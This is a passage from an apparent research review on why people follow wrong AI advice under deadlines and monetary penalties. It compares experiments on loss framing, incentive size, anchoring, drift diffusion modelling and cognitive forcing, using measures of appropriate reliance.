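Both sets of experiments in which people followed wrong advice less often compared having some money at stake with having none. Johnson's experiment and Haduong and Smith's 2025 experiment paid people for being right even in the lower-stakes condition. Under Holstein and colleagues' formula, this difference could matter because a person with nothing at stake who wants only to save effort should always accept the advice. The first few cents give her a reason to check it. Raising the stakes from 50 cents to $1.30 changes her best choice only when she is slightly more likely than the AI to be right.

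People also need some way of doing better than the wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, a little more thought often shows that the tempting answer is wrong. In the film studies, people without AI were right on about 28% of questions, far more often than the AI, so some participants could improve by trusting their memory. Workers who judge hotel reviews at close to chance are much less able to improve by trusting their own judgment. This could explain why the 2024 experiment found so little effect even though its comparison group had no money at stake.

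Neither point explains the increase in overreliance that Johnson found. People who follow wrong advice to save effort should do so less often, or at most equally often, when they have more to gain from being right. The sample was small, so the increase may be due to chance. If it is real, the higher stakes must have changed how people judged the AI's advice, because these participants spent more time on their decisions and still accepted more of its mistakes.

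## Is it the loss wording or the size of the stakes that changes behaviour?

The 2025 hotel-review experiment can't separate the effect of loss wording from the effect of the stakes, because its payment condition changed both. Other researchers have changed one at a time. In one maze experiment, a larger bonus with no threat of loss made people follow wrong AI advice less often. Studies of loss wording alone have had conflicting results, and most of them measured whether people hand over a decision rather than how they judge advice.

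### What the 80-cent deduction changed

The 80-cent deduction in Haduong and Smith's payment condition widened the gap between a right and a wrong answer from 50 cents to $1.30. If p is a participant's chance of being right, her average pay per review under payment pressure is:

0.50 × p − 0.80 × (1 − p) = 1.30 × p − 0.80

A participant breaks even when her accuracy is 0.80 ÷ 1.30, or 61.5%. Actual accuracy was about 55%, so the typical participant would lose 8.5 cents per review on average, or 68 cents over the eight reviews in the condition. The same accuracy would earn her $2.20 in the baseline condition, so the deduction turned a gain into a loss. She had to judge every review, so she couldn't avoid the loss by skipping the hard ones.

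A wage guarantee may have weakened the threat of losing money. Haduong and Smith guaranteed $20 an hour and topped up anyone who earned less, so participants received at least $10 for a session of about 30 minutes. Base pay was $6. Adding the average results of the three conditions ($2.20, −$0.68 and about $2.08 under time pressure) gives about $9.60, before the prize from a separate lottery question. On these figures, a typical participant was close to or below the $10 minimum, and the top-up would replace any money she lost below it.

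The top-up matters only if participants knew about it. Haduong and Smith report that participants knew about the bonuses, but not whether they knew about the top-up. Two participants wrote afterwards that they were determined not to "lose some bonus", so the deduction felt real to at least some people. The reported average of $33 an hour is also hard to reconcile with the pay rules. Half an hour at that rate comes to $16.50, while $9.60 plus the top lottery prize of $3.85 is $13.45. Fast workers may have raised the hourly average, or participants may not have actually lost all the money deducted under the rules.

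### A comparison that changes only the wording

To test loss wording alone, an experimenter could pay one group 50 cents for each right answer and give another group $4.00 at the start, then deduct 50 cents for each error. Over eight reviews, people with the same number of right answers would earn the same amount in either group. The last column shows the pay in Haduong and Smith's payment condition.

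| Right answers out of 8 | 50 cents earned per right answer | $4.00 granted, 50 cents deducted per error | 50 cents per right answer, minus 80 cents per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 6 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $1.40 |
| 5 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $0.10 |
| 4 | $2.00 | $2.00 | −$1.20 |
| 2 | $1.00 | $1.00 | −$3.80 |

If people in the first two arrangements used the advice differently, the wording would be the cause. None of the penalty experiments described so far included both arrangements.

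Two more groups would show the effect of larger stakes. One would earn $1.30 for each right answer, and the other would start with $10.40 and lose $1.30 for each error. At 55% accuracy these groups would average $5.72 instead of $2.20, so the experimenter would have to cut their fixed fee by $3.52 to keep total pay the same. Otherwise, higher total pay could explain a difference in behaviour.

### What differed between Johnson's groups

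Loss wording probably doesn't explain the higher overreliance in Johnson's high-stakes group, because both groups had a bonus to lose. Johnson told low-stakes participants that their bonus would be reduced if they missed the accuracy target, and high-stakes participants that they risked losing theirs. The high-stakes wording is a little stronger, but the groups differed far more in the size of the bonus, the accuracy they needed, the severity of the disease and the on-screen warning. Any one of these differences, or several together, could have produced the result.

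The higher accuracy target may even have given some high-stakes participants less reason to try. If both bonuses shrank evenly, the low-stakes bonus fell from £1.50 at 30 right answers out of 40 to zero at 24, or 25 pence per answer. The high-stakes bonus fell from £4.50 at 36 right answers to zero at 30, or 75 pence per answer. Someone with 28 right answers, the score from copying the AI every time, would gain 25 pence from one more right answer in the low-stakes group and nothing in the high-stakes group. A high-stakes participant who suspected she couldn't reach 30 right answers (75%) therefore had no financial reason to look for the AI's mistakes, although the story about suffering creatures still gave her another reason.

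### A larger bonus and nothing to lose

Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose maze study was one reason for Johnson's original prediction, varied how much people could earn, with no threat of loss. In the fourth experiment of *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), 114 people looked for the exits of mazes of 50 by 50 squares, with an AI's answer on the screen. Half also saw the AI's route highlighted. Everyone did one block of mazes for 1 cent per correct answer and another for 50 cents, in random order.

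People followed the AI's wrong answers less often when a maze was worth 50 cents than when it was worth 1 cent. The estimated difference was 0.93 (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46). This appears to be in log-odds, which would make the odds of following a wrong answer about 2.5 times as high at 1 cent as at 50 cents.

The result is credible but narrow. Each person apparently saw only about two wrong answers at each bonus level. The researchers also did not measure underreliance, so people may simply have become warier of the AI in general. The within-subjects design could have enlarged the effect too, because people may have saved their effort for the better-paid cases, as in the 2024 hotel-review experiment. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose this design because people judge sums of money against a reference point.

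The two amounts also differ in whether they make checking the advice worthwhile. Under Holstein and colleagues' formula, a person who values the effort of checking at more than a cent should accept any advice when a right answer earns 1 cent, but at 50 cents checking would often be worth the effort. Checking a maze also gives a definite answer, because a person who traces the AI's route can see whether it goes through a wall.

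### The same money, described as a gain or a loss

Two studies varied the wording and reached opposite conclusions about whether the threat of loss makes people more willing to use AI. Both concern algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm that performs better.

*Humans' Use of AI Assistance* (Bockstedt and Buckman, 2025) describes experiments in which people could delegate tasks to a human assistant or an AI. Participants who earned money for good performance strongly preferred the human, even when there was evidence that the AI did better. When poor performance instead cost them part of a sum they already held, they delegated to the human and the AI at similar rates. This pattern appeared at different incentive sizes and with both simpler and more complex tasks, which suggests that the wording mattered independently of the amount. Bockstedt and Buckman attribute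 the change to greater situational awareness, meaning that people facing a loss paid closer attention to the task. The loss wording may not have increased use of the AI, because the rates could also have become similar if people delegated less to the human.

Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024), in *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, expected a similar result and found the reverse. Their 200 students first did a tedious coding task, so that they would feel they had earned their money. One group received a €5 note and then faced an investment decision that could cost them €3. The other received €2 and could gain €3. Each student chose whether a robo-adviser or a human expert would make the decision:

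- In the loss group, the robo-adviser had a 30% chance of losing the €3 and the expert a 40% chance.
- In the gain group, the robo-adviser had a 70% chance of winning the €3 and the expert a 60% chance.

Everyone therefore ended up with either €2 or €5, and the average payout was €4.10 with the robo-adviser and €3.80 with the expert, whether the wording described gains or losses. The expert offered the same two outcomes with worse odds, so no attitude to risk could justify choosing him. Yet 23% of the loss group did, compared with 9% of the gain group (p = 0.007). The difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 4 to 24. Bizer and colleagues suggest that losing money already in hand felt more serious, and cite earlier experiments in which people avoided algorithms more when the consequences were more serious.

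Loss wording moved choices towards an even split in both studies, so the two results may be less contradictory than they look. Bockstedt and Buckman's participants started with a strong preference for the human, and Bizer and colleagues' started with 91% in favour of the algorithm. Loss wording might have this effect by making people less consistent, but this is a guess, and it fits poorly with the idea that losses make people more attentive.

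Bizer and colleagues describe a third result, from an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2023) on recommendations for risky decisions. The difference between gains and losses affected people's trust in human recommendations but not in a computer's. Bizer and colleagues note that their own finding does not support this.

### Why delegating differs from judging advice

A person who delegates decides once, before she sees any answers, so she only needs to know whether she or the AI is right more often. Suppose the AI is right on 70 of 100 cases and she is right on 60. If she must delegate all of them or none, she should delegate them all. The AI will get 30 wrong, but she will have had no chance to reject its answer in any particular case.

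If she sees each piece of advice and keeps the final say, she can get more than 70 cases right. Her own answers might be right on 18 of the 30 cases that the AI gets wrong, so she would get 88 right if she always knew when to overrule it. Loss wording could make her more willing to delegate, or more suspicious of algorithms, without changing how well she recognises a bad answer.

Delegation also means giving up control. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf designed two experiments, on hiring and forecasting, to examine how much of people's aversion to algorithms is discomfort with handing over authority. People who receive advice but make the final decision themselves have less reason for that discomfort. Participants in Bizer and colleagues' experiment also knew how likely each adviser was to succeed, whereas the hotel-review participants had no accuracy figure for the AI. Neither delegation study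 is therefore a basis for predicting how loss wording would affect RAIR or RSR.

### Loss-framed pay outside AI

Employers and economists have tested how pay is worded much more often than AI researchers have. *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* (Ferraro and Tracy, 2022) combined 26 experiments in which people worked for equivalent pay described as either a gain or a loss. The tasks included typing, sorting beans, inspecting factory goods and selling cars.

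Loss framing raised productivity by 0.16 standard deviations on average, enough to move a median worker to about the 56th percentile. The effect was 0.33 standard deviations in laboratory experiments but only 0.02 in field experiments. IZA World of Labor describes one of the more striking laboratory results, in which students worked at 57% of maximum productivity for a bonus and at 74% under an equivalent penalty.

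Ferraro and Tracy doubt that the laboratory itself explains the gap. Small experiments produce erratic estimates, and if researchers publish mainly the large positive ones, the average comes out too high. When Ferraro and Tracy adjusted for the studies that seemed to be missing, the laboratory figure fell from 0.33 to 0.02. In their new experiment, in which each worker tried both contracts, the figure was 0.12. They could detect the effect only among the one in five workers who preferred the loss-framed contract. These workers produced less than the others under the gain-framed contract, and the loss framing only brought them up to the others' level.

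Loss framing can also backfire. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) randomly assigned 294 car dealerships to receive sales bonuses either afterwards or in advance. The company took back the advance if the dealership missed its target. The researchers estimate that paying in advance reduced sales by 5%, or $45 million in revenue over four months, though they call their estimates somewhat imprecise. They attribute the harm partly to stronger incentives to game the scheme. Ferraro and Tracy's meta-analysis already included results from a four-month dealership experiment by Pierce and colleagues, so this is not independent evidence.

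People can be strongly loss averse when choosing between gambles even if loss framing has only a small average effect on their work. Bizer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 607 estimates by Brown and colleagues (2021), which estimated that people weigh a loss 1.8 to 2.1 times as heavily as an equal gain. People may dislike a loss-framed contract that much and still not work much harder under it. That ratio is therefore a poor guide to how a deduction will change people's use of advice.

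Most of these experiments also measured output that rises with effort, such as the amount a person types. Accuracy on hotel reviews may not improve with effort in the same way. Ferraro and Tracy mention earlier work suggesting that loss framing may fail when a task requires special knowledge or the goal is out of reach. Both conditions could apply to hotel reviews, where the typical participant could not break even.

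### A trial with a time limit and three penalties

In August 2026, Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky registered a trial that varies the size of a penalty while people count objects in pictures, with a fixed time for each task (*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, 2026). They planned to recruit 400 people, who each complete three sets of 30 tasks. In one of the first two sets, participants can press one button to reveal an AI's answer, which is right two-thirds of the time, and another to copy it into their response.

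Everyone starts each set with $4.50 and earns 25 cents for a right answer. A wrong answer costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group. Since all three groups face deductions, differences between them should reflect the size of the deduction rather than the presence of loss wording. The last column shows the average result of copying the AI's answer on all 30 tasks.

| Penalty per error | Gap between right and wrong | Accuracy needed to break even | Always copying the AI |
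|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 cents | 37.5 cents | 33% | +$3.75 |
| 25 cents | 50 cents | 50% | +$2.50 |
| 37.5 cents | 62.5 cents | 60% | +$1.25 |

Unlike the hotel-review participants, people here can make money at every penalty level just by following the AI. Before the third set, they state the most they would pay for access to the AI. The computer then draws a price between $0.05 and $1.05. Anyone whose offer is at least that high gets access and pays the drawn price, so it is in their interest to state what the AI is worth to them.

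The researchers' main hypotheses are that people will attempt more tasks with the AI, pay more for access to it when penalties are larger, and pay more the more they think it improves their accuracy. Even people with no loss aversion would pay more when penalties are larger. If the AI raises someone's accuracy by five percentage points over 30 tasks, access is worth about 56, 75 or 94 cents as the penalty rises. Payments would have to rise more steeply than this to suggest that losses weigh more than gains.

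The main outcomes are the number of tasks attempted, accuracy and willingness to pay, none of which separates overreliance from underreliance. The button records should allow the researchers to calculate how often people copied wrong answers. But every group has a time limit and a penalty, so the trial can't measure the effect of adding either one. Chupak and colleagues calculate that they can detect a 1.9-point change in accuracy between work with and without the AI, though the same assumptions imply that the AI's benefit would have to differ by nearly 5 points between two penalty groups to be detected reliably. Data collection was due to end on 7 October 2026, and the registration lists no results.

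## Why would pressure make people worse at telling good advice from bad?

People in a hurry can follow more wrong advice without becoming worse at judging it, because deferring to the AI more often may be the best they can do in the time they have. It therefore helps to work out how a sensible person would respond to a deadline or a penalty before looking for a flaw in people's thinking.

### What a sensible person would do against the clock

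Suppose a participant and an AI answer the same 100 questions, each with two possible answers. The AI is right on 70 and she is right on 60. Their errors are independent, meaning she does no worse on the questions the AI gets wrong. They disagree on 46 questions, and the AI is right on 28 of those. If a deadline cuts her accuracy to 50%, they disagree on 50 questions and the AI is right on 35 of those, so it is right in 70% of the disagreements instead of 61%.

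If she had no way of telling who was right, she should side with the AI in every disagreement, with or without the deadline. Usually she has some clue. Suppose that in half of the disagreements where the AI is wrong, and a quarter of those where it is right, she spots a detail in the question that makes the AI's answer look wrong. With plenty of time, she spots such a detail in nine disagreements where the AI is wrong and seven where it is right, so she should keep her own answer when she sees one. Under the deadline, the figures are about 7.5 and 8.75, so she should follow the AI despite the detail.

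| | Plenty of time, acts on the clue | Deadline, acts on the clue | Deadline, always follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| RSR | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Right answers out of 100 | 72 | 69 | 70 |

Her RSR falls from 50% to zero, yet following the AI every time is now her best policy. The gap between how often she follows right and wrong advice also disappears, although the clue is as informative as before. So when this gap shrinks under a deadline, people may still be able to judge advice but have stopped doing so because it is no longer worthwhile.

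In practice, errors usually overlap because some questions are hard for everyone. If the number of questions that the participant and the AI both get wrong rises by eight, but each one's overall accuracy stays the same, the AI is right on 20 of their disagreements and she is right on 10, which makes deferring to the AI even more attractive.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use signal detection theory to separate the two things that the gap mixes up. One number, d′, measures how well a person distinguishes right advice from wrong. Another, c, measures her general tendency to reject advice. Their formula for accuracy, rewritten with RAIR and RSR, is:

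Accuracy = H × A + H × (1 − A) × RSR + (1 − H) × A × RAIR

Here H is the person's accuracy alone and A is the AI's. The first term covers cases where both are right, and the formula assumes that people never change an answer the AI agrees with. A deadline can lower final accuracy by lowering H, even if RAIR and RSR stay the same.

People often start out too reluctant to take advice. Across ten datasets on tasks such as skin cancer diagnosis and spotting deepfakes, Berger and colleagues found that people disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases, and the AI was right in most of those. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. In every 100 cases, they got about 17 or 18 of the disagreements right, and would have got 21 right by always siding with the AI. Under those conditions, a deadline that made people defer more could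 improve their decisions. It could not in the 2025 hotel-review experiment, where half of the advice was wrong.

### A penalty for every error

A penalty that applies equally to every wrong answer doesn't change which answer is more likely to be right. Let q be the chance that the AI is right in a disagreement, γ the reward for a right answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. Her expected payoffs are:

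Follow the AI: q × γ − (1 − q) × β

Keep her own answer: (1 − q) × γ − q × β

On average, following the AI pays (2q − 1) × (γ + β) more than rejecting its advice. A bigger penalty makes this difference larger but never changes its sign. If the AI is right in 61% of disagreements, following it is worth about 11 cents per disagreement with a 50-cent reward, and about 28 cents with an 80-cent penalty added. Loss aversion has the same effect as a larger β, so it doesn't change which choice is better. Her attitude to risk doesn't either, because both choices lead to the same two possible payments and only the odds differ.

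The argument fails when some errors are worse than others. A doctor who thinks a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm should lean towards the answer "cancer", whoever suggested it. People who are allowed to decline to answer, as in the film-question experiments, should also decline more often when errors cost money.

Otherwise, money at risk can alter reliance only indirectly, by changing how much effort people make, what they pay attention to, or what they believe about themselves and the AI. It can also give them a reason to follow advice regardless of whether it is right, such as a wish to share responsibility. Haduong and Smith found that more risk-averse participants followed correct advice less often, which the calculation doesn't predict. Perhaps cautious people saw their own first answer as the safe choice, though it was no safer than the AI's.

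### Less time to check

Judging advice means comparing it with the evidence. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier research in which the stress of time pressure narrowed people's attention, reduced their working memory and led them to use less of the information they had. People who check less have less evidence about which advice is wrong. If they are just as willing overall to follow the AI, RAIR and RSR both fall, and they decide faster.

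In the hotel-review experiment, hurried participants who saw explanations followed this pattern. But they finished with about ten seconds left on average, so they had time to check more than they did, and feeling hurried seems to have mattered more than running out of time.

It is also unclear whether hurried people check everything faster or stop checking. *Accelerated Neurocomputation in Human Decision-Making Under Time Pressure* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a brain-recording study of risky choices made without AI, supports the first possibility. Under time pressure, participants spent less time on the final stage of choosing, but the researchers found no sign that the brain suppressed any one process and concluded that it did the same work faster.

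Some evidence from AI experiments suggests that some people give up on checking the AI's advice. In Swaroop and colleagues' pilot studies for the alien-medicine puzzles, many people said they had either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily. One of Haduong and Smith's participants said they went along with the AI in the timed cases but looked for typos in the others. Average scores can't show whether a few people stopped checking or the whole group checked a little less.

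### Stopping too close to the AI's answer

Anchoring is a more specific explanation for overreliance. Suppose an AI estimates that 60% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, and a pathologist with enough time to study the evidence would reach the true figure of 40%. She starts at the AI's estimate and moves five points away from it for every two seconds of thought, so she needs eight seconds. If she has to stop after six, she ends at 45%. If the AI had suggested 42%, she would have reached 40% within those six seconds.

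When people see the advice first, stopping early should make them answer faster and follow both right and wrong advice more often. The 18-point rise in overreliance in the alien-medicine experiment fits this prediction. Pathologists also gave the AI's figure more weight under time pressure, which fits because the figure was on the screen and their own first estimates were two weeks old.

Both results are also consistent with people sensibly deferring to the AI. Swaroop and colleagues say they believe anchoring is involved, but their experiment tested one of its consequences, not the process itself. They cite research in which even an arbitrary anchor swayed people's judgements, but their own AI was usually right, so participants had good reason to rely on it. The experiment therefore can't show whether hurried people would also have relied on a worthless recommendation.

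If people answer first, their own answer may become the anchor, so under a deadline RAIR should fall and RSR should rise. Cao and colleagues found that people followed the AI less when they had little time for the final decision, which fits this explanation. Haduong and Smith's results don't fit it, because RSR fell in the timed condition. Anchoring on the AI's answer doesn't fully explain their results either, because it should have raised RAIR, which fell among people who saw explanations.

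### A head start for the advice

Psychologists often describe quick choices between two options with the drift diffusion model. A person collects noisy evidence, and each piece moves a running total towards one answer or the other. She decides when the total reaches a boundary. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023) defines the drift rate as the speed at which she gathers information, the boundary separation as reflecting her decision strategy, and the non-decision time as covering things like seeing the question and pressing a key. The starting point gives one answer a head start if it lies closer to that answer's boundary.

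A deadline can bring the boundaries closer together, so that she decides on less evidence. Advice can move the starting point, so that she needs less evidence to agree than to disagree. The chance that she ends up agreeing with the advice is:

(1 − e^(−2vz)) ÷ (1 − e^(−2va))

Here a is the distance between the boundaries, z is the distance from the starting point to the boundary for disagreeing, and v is the drift rate towards the advice, which is negative when the evidence goes against it. Noise is set to 1. The table uses invented values, with a drift rate of 0.5 towards the right answer, boundaries 2 or 1.2 apart, and a starting point either in the middle or 0.2 closer to the advice.

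| Boundaries | Starting point | Agrees with right advice | Agrees with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart | Middle | 73% | 27% |
| Far apart | Closer to the advice | 81% | 36% |
| Close together | Middle | 65% | 35% |
| Close together | Closer to the advice | 79% | 53% |

The head start is the same size in the second and fourth rows, but it has more effect when the boundaries are close. A deadline could therefore sharply increase someone's overreliance without changing their bias towards the AI. In this example, her agreement with right advice falls only from 81% to 79%, while her agreement with wrong advice rises from 36% to 53%.

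van Rossum (2025), in *Under Pressure*, applied the model to advice under time pressure. In this master's thesis at Utrecht University, 74 participants judged images that looked like QR codes, with and without time pressure. Some received advice from an AI and others from a human, and the advice was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Advice affected decisions mainly through the starting point. The bias towards agreeing was stronger under time pressure and with the more accurate advice.

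The effect of time pressure depended on whether the adviser was an AI or a human and on how accurate the advice was. When people had enough time, they started with a bias against the 60%-accurate AI. Time pressure reduced this bias, but it did not make people rely more on the 80%-accurate AI. With human advisers, time pressure increased agreement only when the advice was highly accurate.

A sensible person choosing between two answers should start out leaning slightly towards advice that is right 60% of the time. Starting with a bias against it wastes information, so time pressure may have corrected a mistake here. The thesis is the most direct test of how a deadline affects this initial leaning, but it is a small student project. The same people also did both the timed and untimed conditions, so one condition may have affected their choices in the other.

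Other studies find that AI influences different parts of the model. Participants in *A race to belief* (2025) chose whether to consult an AI or a human. Their starting point was close to neutral, but their drift rate favoured the AI for knowledge questions and the human for social ones. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people checked X-rays for fractures with advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or a person. With the algorithm's advice, they took longer and set their boundaries further apart. These tasks differ from each other and from van Rossum's, so a head start may not be the main effect of AI advice in general.

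### Effort that doesn't help, or gets in the way

If a penalty makes people try harder, they should take longer, but they will use advice better only if the extra effort gives them better evidence. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, reviewed 74 studies and found that the most common result was no change in average performance. They argue that extra effort helps only when people have the skills the task requires. In one example they cite, Libby and Lipe (1992) asked people to remember 28 checks that an accountant might look for in an audit. Those paid for right answers worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 checks instead of 9.8, but they did hardly any better at recognising checks on a list.

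Trying harder does little to help people tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. Under payment pressure, Haduong and Smith's participants spent 40% longer on their first answers and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy changed little. Wasted effort explains that result, but not why RSR fell in two of the three explanation groups.

Camerer and Hogarth also found that introducing a small payment for performance changed behaviour more often than raising an existing one. This matches the experiments with AI advice, in which people overrelied less when offered some money than when offered none. Camerer and Hogarth describe their review as closer to an informed essay because it did not sample studies systematically.

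Trying harder can make people less accurate if it leads them to abandon good advice. Camerer and Hogarth describe an experiment by Arkes and colleagues (1986) in which people predicted whether students had won honours, based on the students' grades. Participants had a formula that was right 70% of the time, and the researchers warned them it was hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly used it and got 66% right. Those who earned 10 cents per trial tended to abandon it and got 63% right. Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, found the same with predictions of bond ratings.

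People who drop good advice to work things out themselves should have a lower RAIR, a higher RSR and longer decision times, but later work doesn't consistently support this. Incentives made people rely more on an algorithm in Greiner and colleagues' price-estimation study (2024), and payment pressure did not raise RSR in the hotel-review experiment. The older studies show only that money can sometimes drive people away from useful advice.

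### Doubting oneself, or the AI

Johnson suggests that the virtual creatures' X-rays were complicated enough to make participants unsure of their own diagnoses. This doubt may have led them to defer to the AI when more was at stake. If so, higher stakes should make people follow both right and wrong advice more often and take longer to decide.

His results point in that direction. Median RAIR was 0.61 at low stakes and 0.67 at high stakes, while median RSR was 0.42 at low stakes and 0.33 at high stakes. The two medians add up to about 1 in each group, which roughly suggests that participants could barely tell right advice from wrong at either level. If so, higher stakes made them more willing to follow the AI but no worse at judging its advice. However, neither difference was statistically significant, and Johnson reports no measure of participants' confidence in their own diagnoses, so the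 idea that higher stakes made them doubt themselves remains a conjecture. In the film-question experiments, which did measure confidence, having money at stake lowered it only slightly.

Haduong and Smith suspect that payment pressure had nearly the opposite effect on participants who saw explanations written by ChatGPT, making them more sceptical because the explanations could seem generic. One explanation was that a review was deceptive because it praised the hotel too much and mentioned no downsides. ChatGPT could also write an explanation for either answer, so a plausible explanation was not evidence that the advice was right.

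Scepticism alone can't explain why both RAIR and RSR fell in this group. It could account for the fall in RAIR, but people who distrust the AI should also reject more of its wrong advice, which would have raised RSR rather than lowered it by 8 points. Haduong and Smith did not measure scepticism during the task, and they note that longer decision times could mean either more care or less trust.

### Sharing the responsibility

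Diffusion of responsibility is people's tendency to feel less responsible for a decision when someone else has a part in it. As stakes rise, following the AI may become attractive because it gives people an excuse if things go wrong. They would then follow more of both the good and the bad advice, and would have no particular reason to take longer to decide.

Auditors, who can be sued over their mistakes, behaved in this way in an experiment with 118 practitioners. Gomaa, Hunton and Rose (2008), in *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance*, found that the auditors relied more on a decision aid's recommendations when the risk of a lawsuit was high. The auditors also relied on it more when the client's internal controls were weak, but caution alone could explain that, without any wish for an excuse. The researchers were concerned that legal pressure could lead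 auditors to follow a checklist instead of their own judgement. A survey of managers by Gazit and colleagues (2023), which Haduong and Smith cite, also linked the pressure of responsibility to less appropriate reliance on AI. It asked managers what they would do, so it doesn't show how they actually decide.

In Salatino and colleagues' drone experiment (2025), the cadets and officers felt slightly less responsible when they had AI recommendations, which also influenced their decisions in morally difficult cases. This fits the account, but it doesn't show that they followed the AI because they felt less responsible.

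Johnson mentions diffusion of responsibility as a possible reason for the overreliance he found, but did not test it. Participants could not shift the consequences of a mistake to the AI, because a wrong diagnosis threatened their own bonus even if the AI had suggested it. They might still have felt less guilty about a suffering creature if the AI had made the same diagnosis. Johnson also suggests decision inertia, a reluctance to depart from the option already in place, which here would be the AI's diagnosis on the screen.

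### Choking

*Performance under pressure and its impact on compensation* (2025) defines choking as performing worse in a stressful situation despite having the necessary skill. Researchers have proposed two main causes. Anxiety may take up attention that the task needs, or people may become self-conscious about something they normally do automatically. *Very Highly Skilled Individuals Do Not Choke Under Pressure* (2018), a study of professional darts players, distinguishes tasks that depend on effort, such as filling envelopes, from those that depend on precise and often automatic skill. Pressure tends to improve performance on the first kind and harm it on the second, although the darts players held up well, according to the study's title.

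Few people have practised judging AI advice until it became automatic, so anxiety or overload is the more plausible cause. An anxious person has less attention left for comparing the advice with the evidence. RAIR and RSR should both fall, while decision times could lengthen if the person freezes or shorten if they rush.

*Choking under time pressure* (Essl and Jaussi, 2017) combined a deadline with the threat of losing money, but did not involve AI advice. Participants worked under two contracts that paid the same, one described as a bonus and the other as a penalty (a "malus"). Highly loss-averse people did worse under the penalty contract, taking longer to respond and avoiding fewer penalties than other people did. Essl and Jaussi say that choking can explain this, but people who hate losing money may instead work more carefully, which is a bad strategy when pay depends on a deadline.

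Haduong and Smith compare their participants' decline under time pressure to choking. They write that people were anxious about the timer and rushed, but their questionnaires covered trust and attitudes to risk, not anxiety. Their participants also sped up under pressure, whereas Essl and Jaussi's loss-averse participants slowed down. People do little better than chance on the reviews without help, so the participants had little skill to lose. They could still have lost some ability to use the AI's explanations, which had raised both RAIR and RSR in the ChatGPT group when there was no added pressure.

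Haduong and Smith measured risk aversion rather than loss aversion, so they could not check whether loss-averse people suffered most from the penalty. They also applied the two pressures separately, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when someone faces both at once.

### What each account predicts

The table shows each account as if it were the only one that applied. RAIR and RSR require people to answer before they see the advice. In studies that show the advice first, RAIR here means how often people follow right advice, and RSR means how often they reject wrong advice.

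| Account | RAIR | RSR | Decision time | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible deferral under a deadline | Up | Down | Shorter | Follows from the arithmetic, but no experiment isolates it |
| Less checking | Down | Down | Shorter | Faster decisions measured, checking itself not measured |
| Anchoring on the AI's answer | Up | Down | Shorter | Swaroop and colleagues tested one consequence |
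| Anchoring on one's own answer | Down | Up | Shorter | Conjecture, with indirect support from Cao and colleagues |
| Head start for the advice | Up | Down | Shorter when agreeing, longer when disagreeing | Estimated directly by van Rossum |
| More effort without better evidence | Same | Same | Longer | Longer decisions measured, quality of evidence not measured |
| Effort that replaces the advice | Down | Up | Longer | Tested with simple formulas, not AI |
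| Doubt about one's own judgement | Up | Down | Longer | Johnson's conjecture |
| Shared responsibility | Up | Down | Same or shorter | Greater reliance tested with auditors, motive not measured |
| Distrust of generic explanations | Down | Up | Longer | Haduong and Smith's conjecture |
| Choking | Down | Down | Either | Conjecture for AI advice |

Five of the accounts predict a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, so we can't tell them apart by these two scores. Only two accounts, choking and less checking, predict that both scores will fall. They are also the only ones in which people become worse at judging advice.

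Several processes may also operate together. Among Haduong and Smith's participants who saw no explanations, both kinds of pressure lowered RSR but barely changed RAIR, which no single account predicts. The drift diffusion example produces the same pattern when a deadline brings the boundaries closer and the advice has a constant head start. That could explain the timed condition, where people decided faster, but not the payment condition, where they decided more slowly. The penalty would have to work in some other way, perhaps by making people worse at using the evidence even as they took longer over it. Chance could also have produced some of the changes in RSR, which are small.

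## What helps people use AI advice well under pressure?

The best-known remedy for overreliance is to make people answer before they see the AI's advice, but this takes time, and people under a deadline have little of it. Researchers have also tried adapting the advice to the person and giving people more time on cases the AI is likely to get wrong. Some of these tests had no deadline, so their results may not apply to people in a hurry.

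### Answering before the advice appears

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Someone who has already worked on a case can compare the AI's answer with her own reasoning, so she should be less likely to accept it without thinking. In their experiment, designs that forced people to think reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking the most, so they may do less for those who most need prompting to think. There was also a trade-off between how well people performed with a design and how much they liked and trusted it.

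In the alien-medicine experiment, with timers running, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice took 14 seconds longer per alien than people who saw the advice first. In a 20-minute session, they would treat about 22 aliens instead of 29. Average scores per alien were similar, so they would earn about 17 points instead of 22. Answering first is worth the extra time only if a wrong treatment does much more harm than a delayed one.

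### The face-matching experiments

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of holding back advice. Participants had no time limit to decide whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. The researchers concluded that delaying advice can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance.

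The first experiment gives some support to this conclusion. Its 80 participants saw the AI's answer automatically in some blocks and had to press a key to see it in others. When they had to ask, they did so on only 27% of the pairs. In those blocks, they did worse on pairs the AI got right and somewhat better on pairs it got wrong, though the improvement was not significant by itself. Much of the harm came from never seeing good advice rather than from rejecting it. When people did ask, they were more likely to follow the advice than when it appeared automatically.

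In the second experiment, people could ask to see the AI's score for how similar the faces were. They followed the AI's advice less often when they asked for the score, apparently because they asked when they already doubted the advice.

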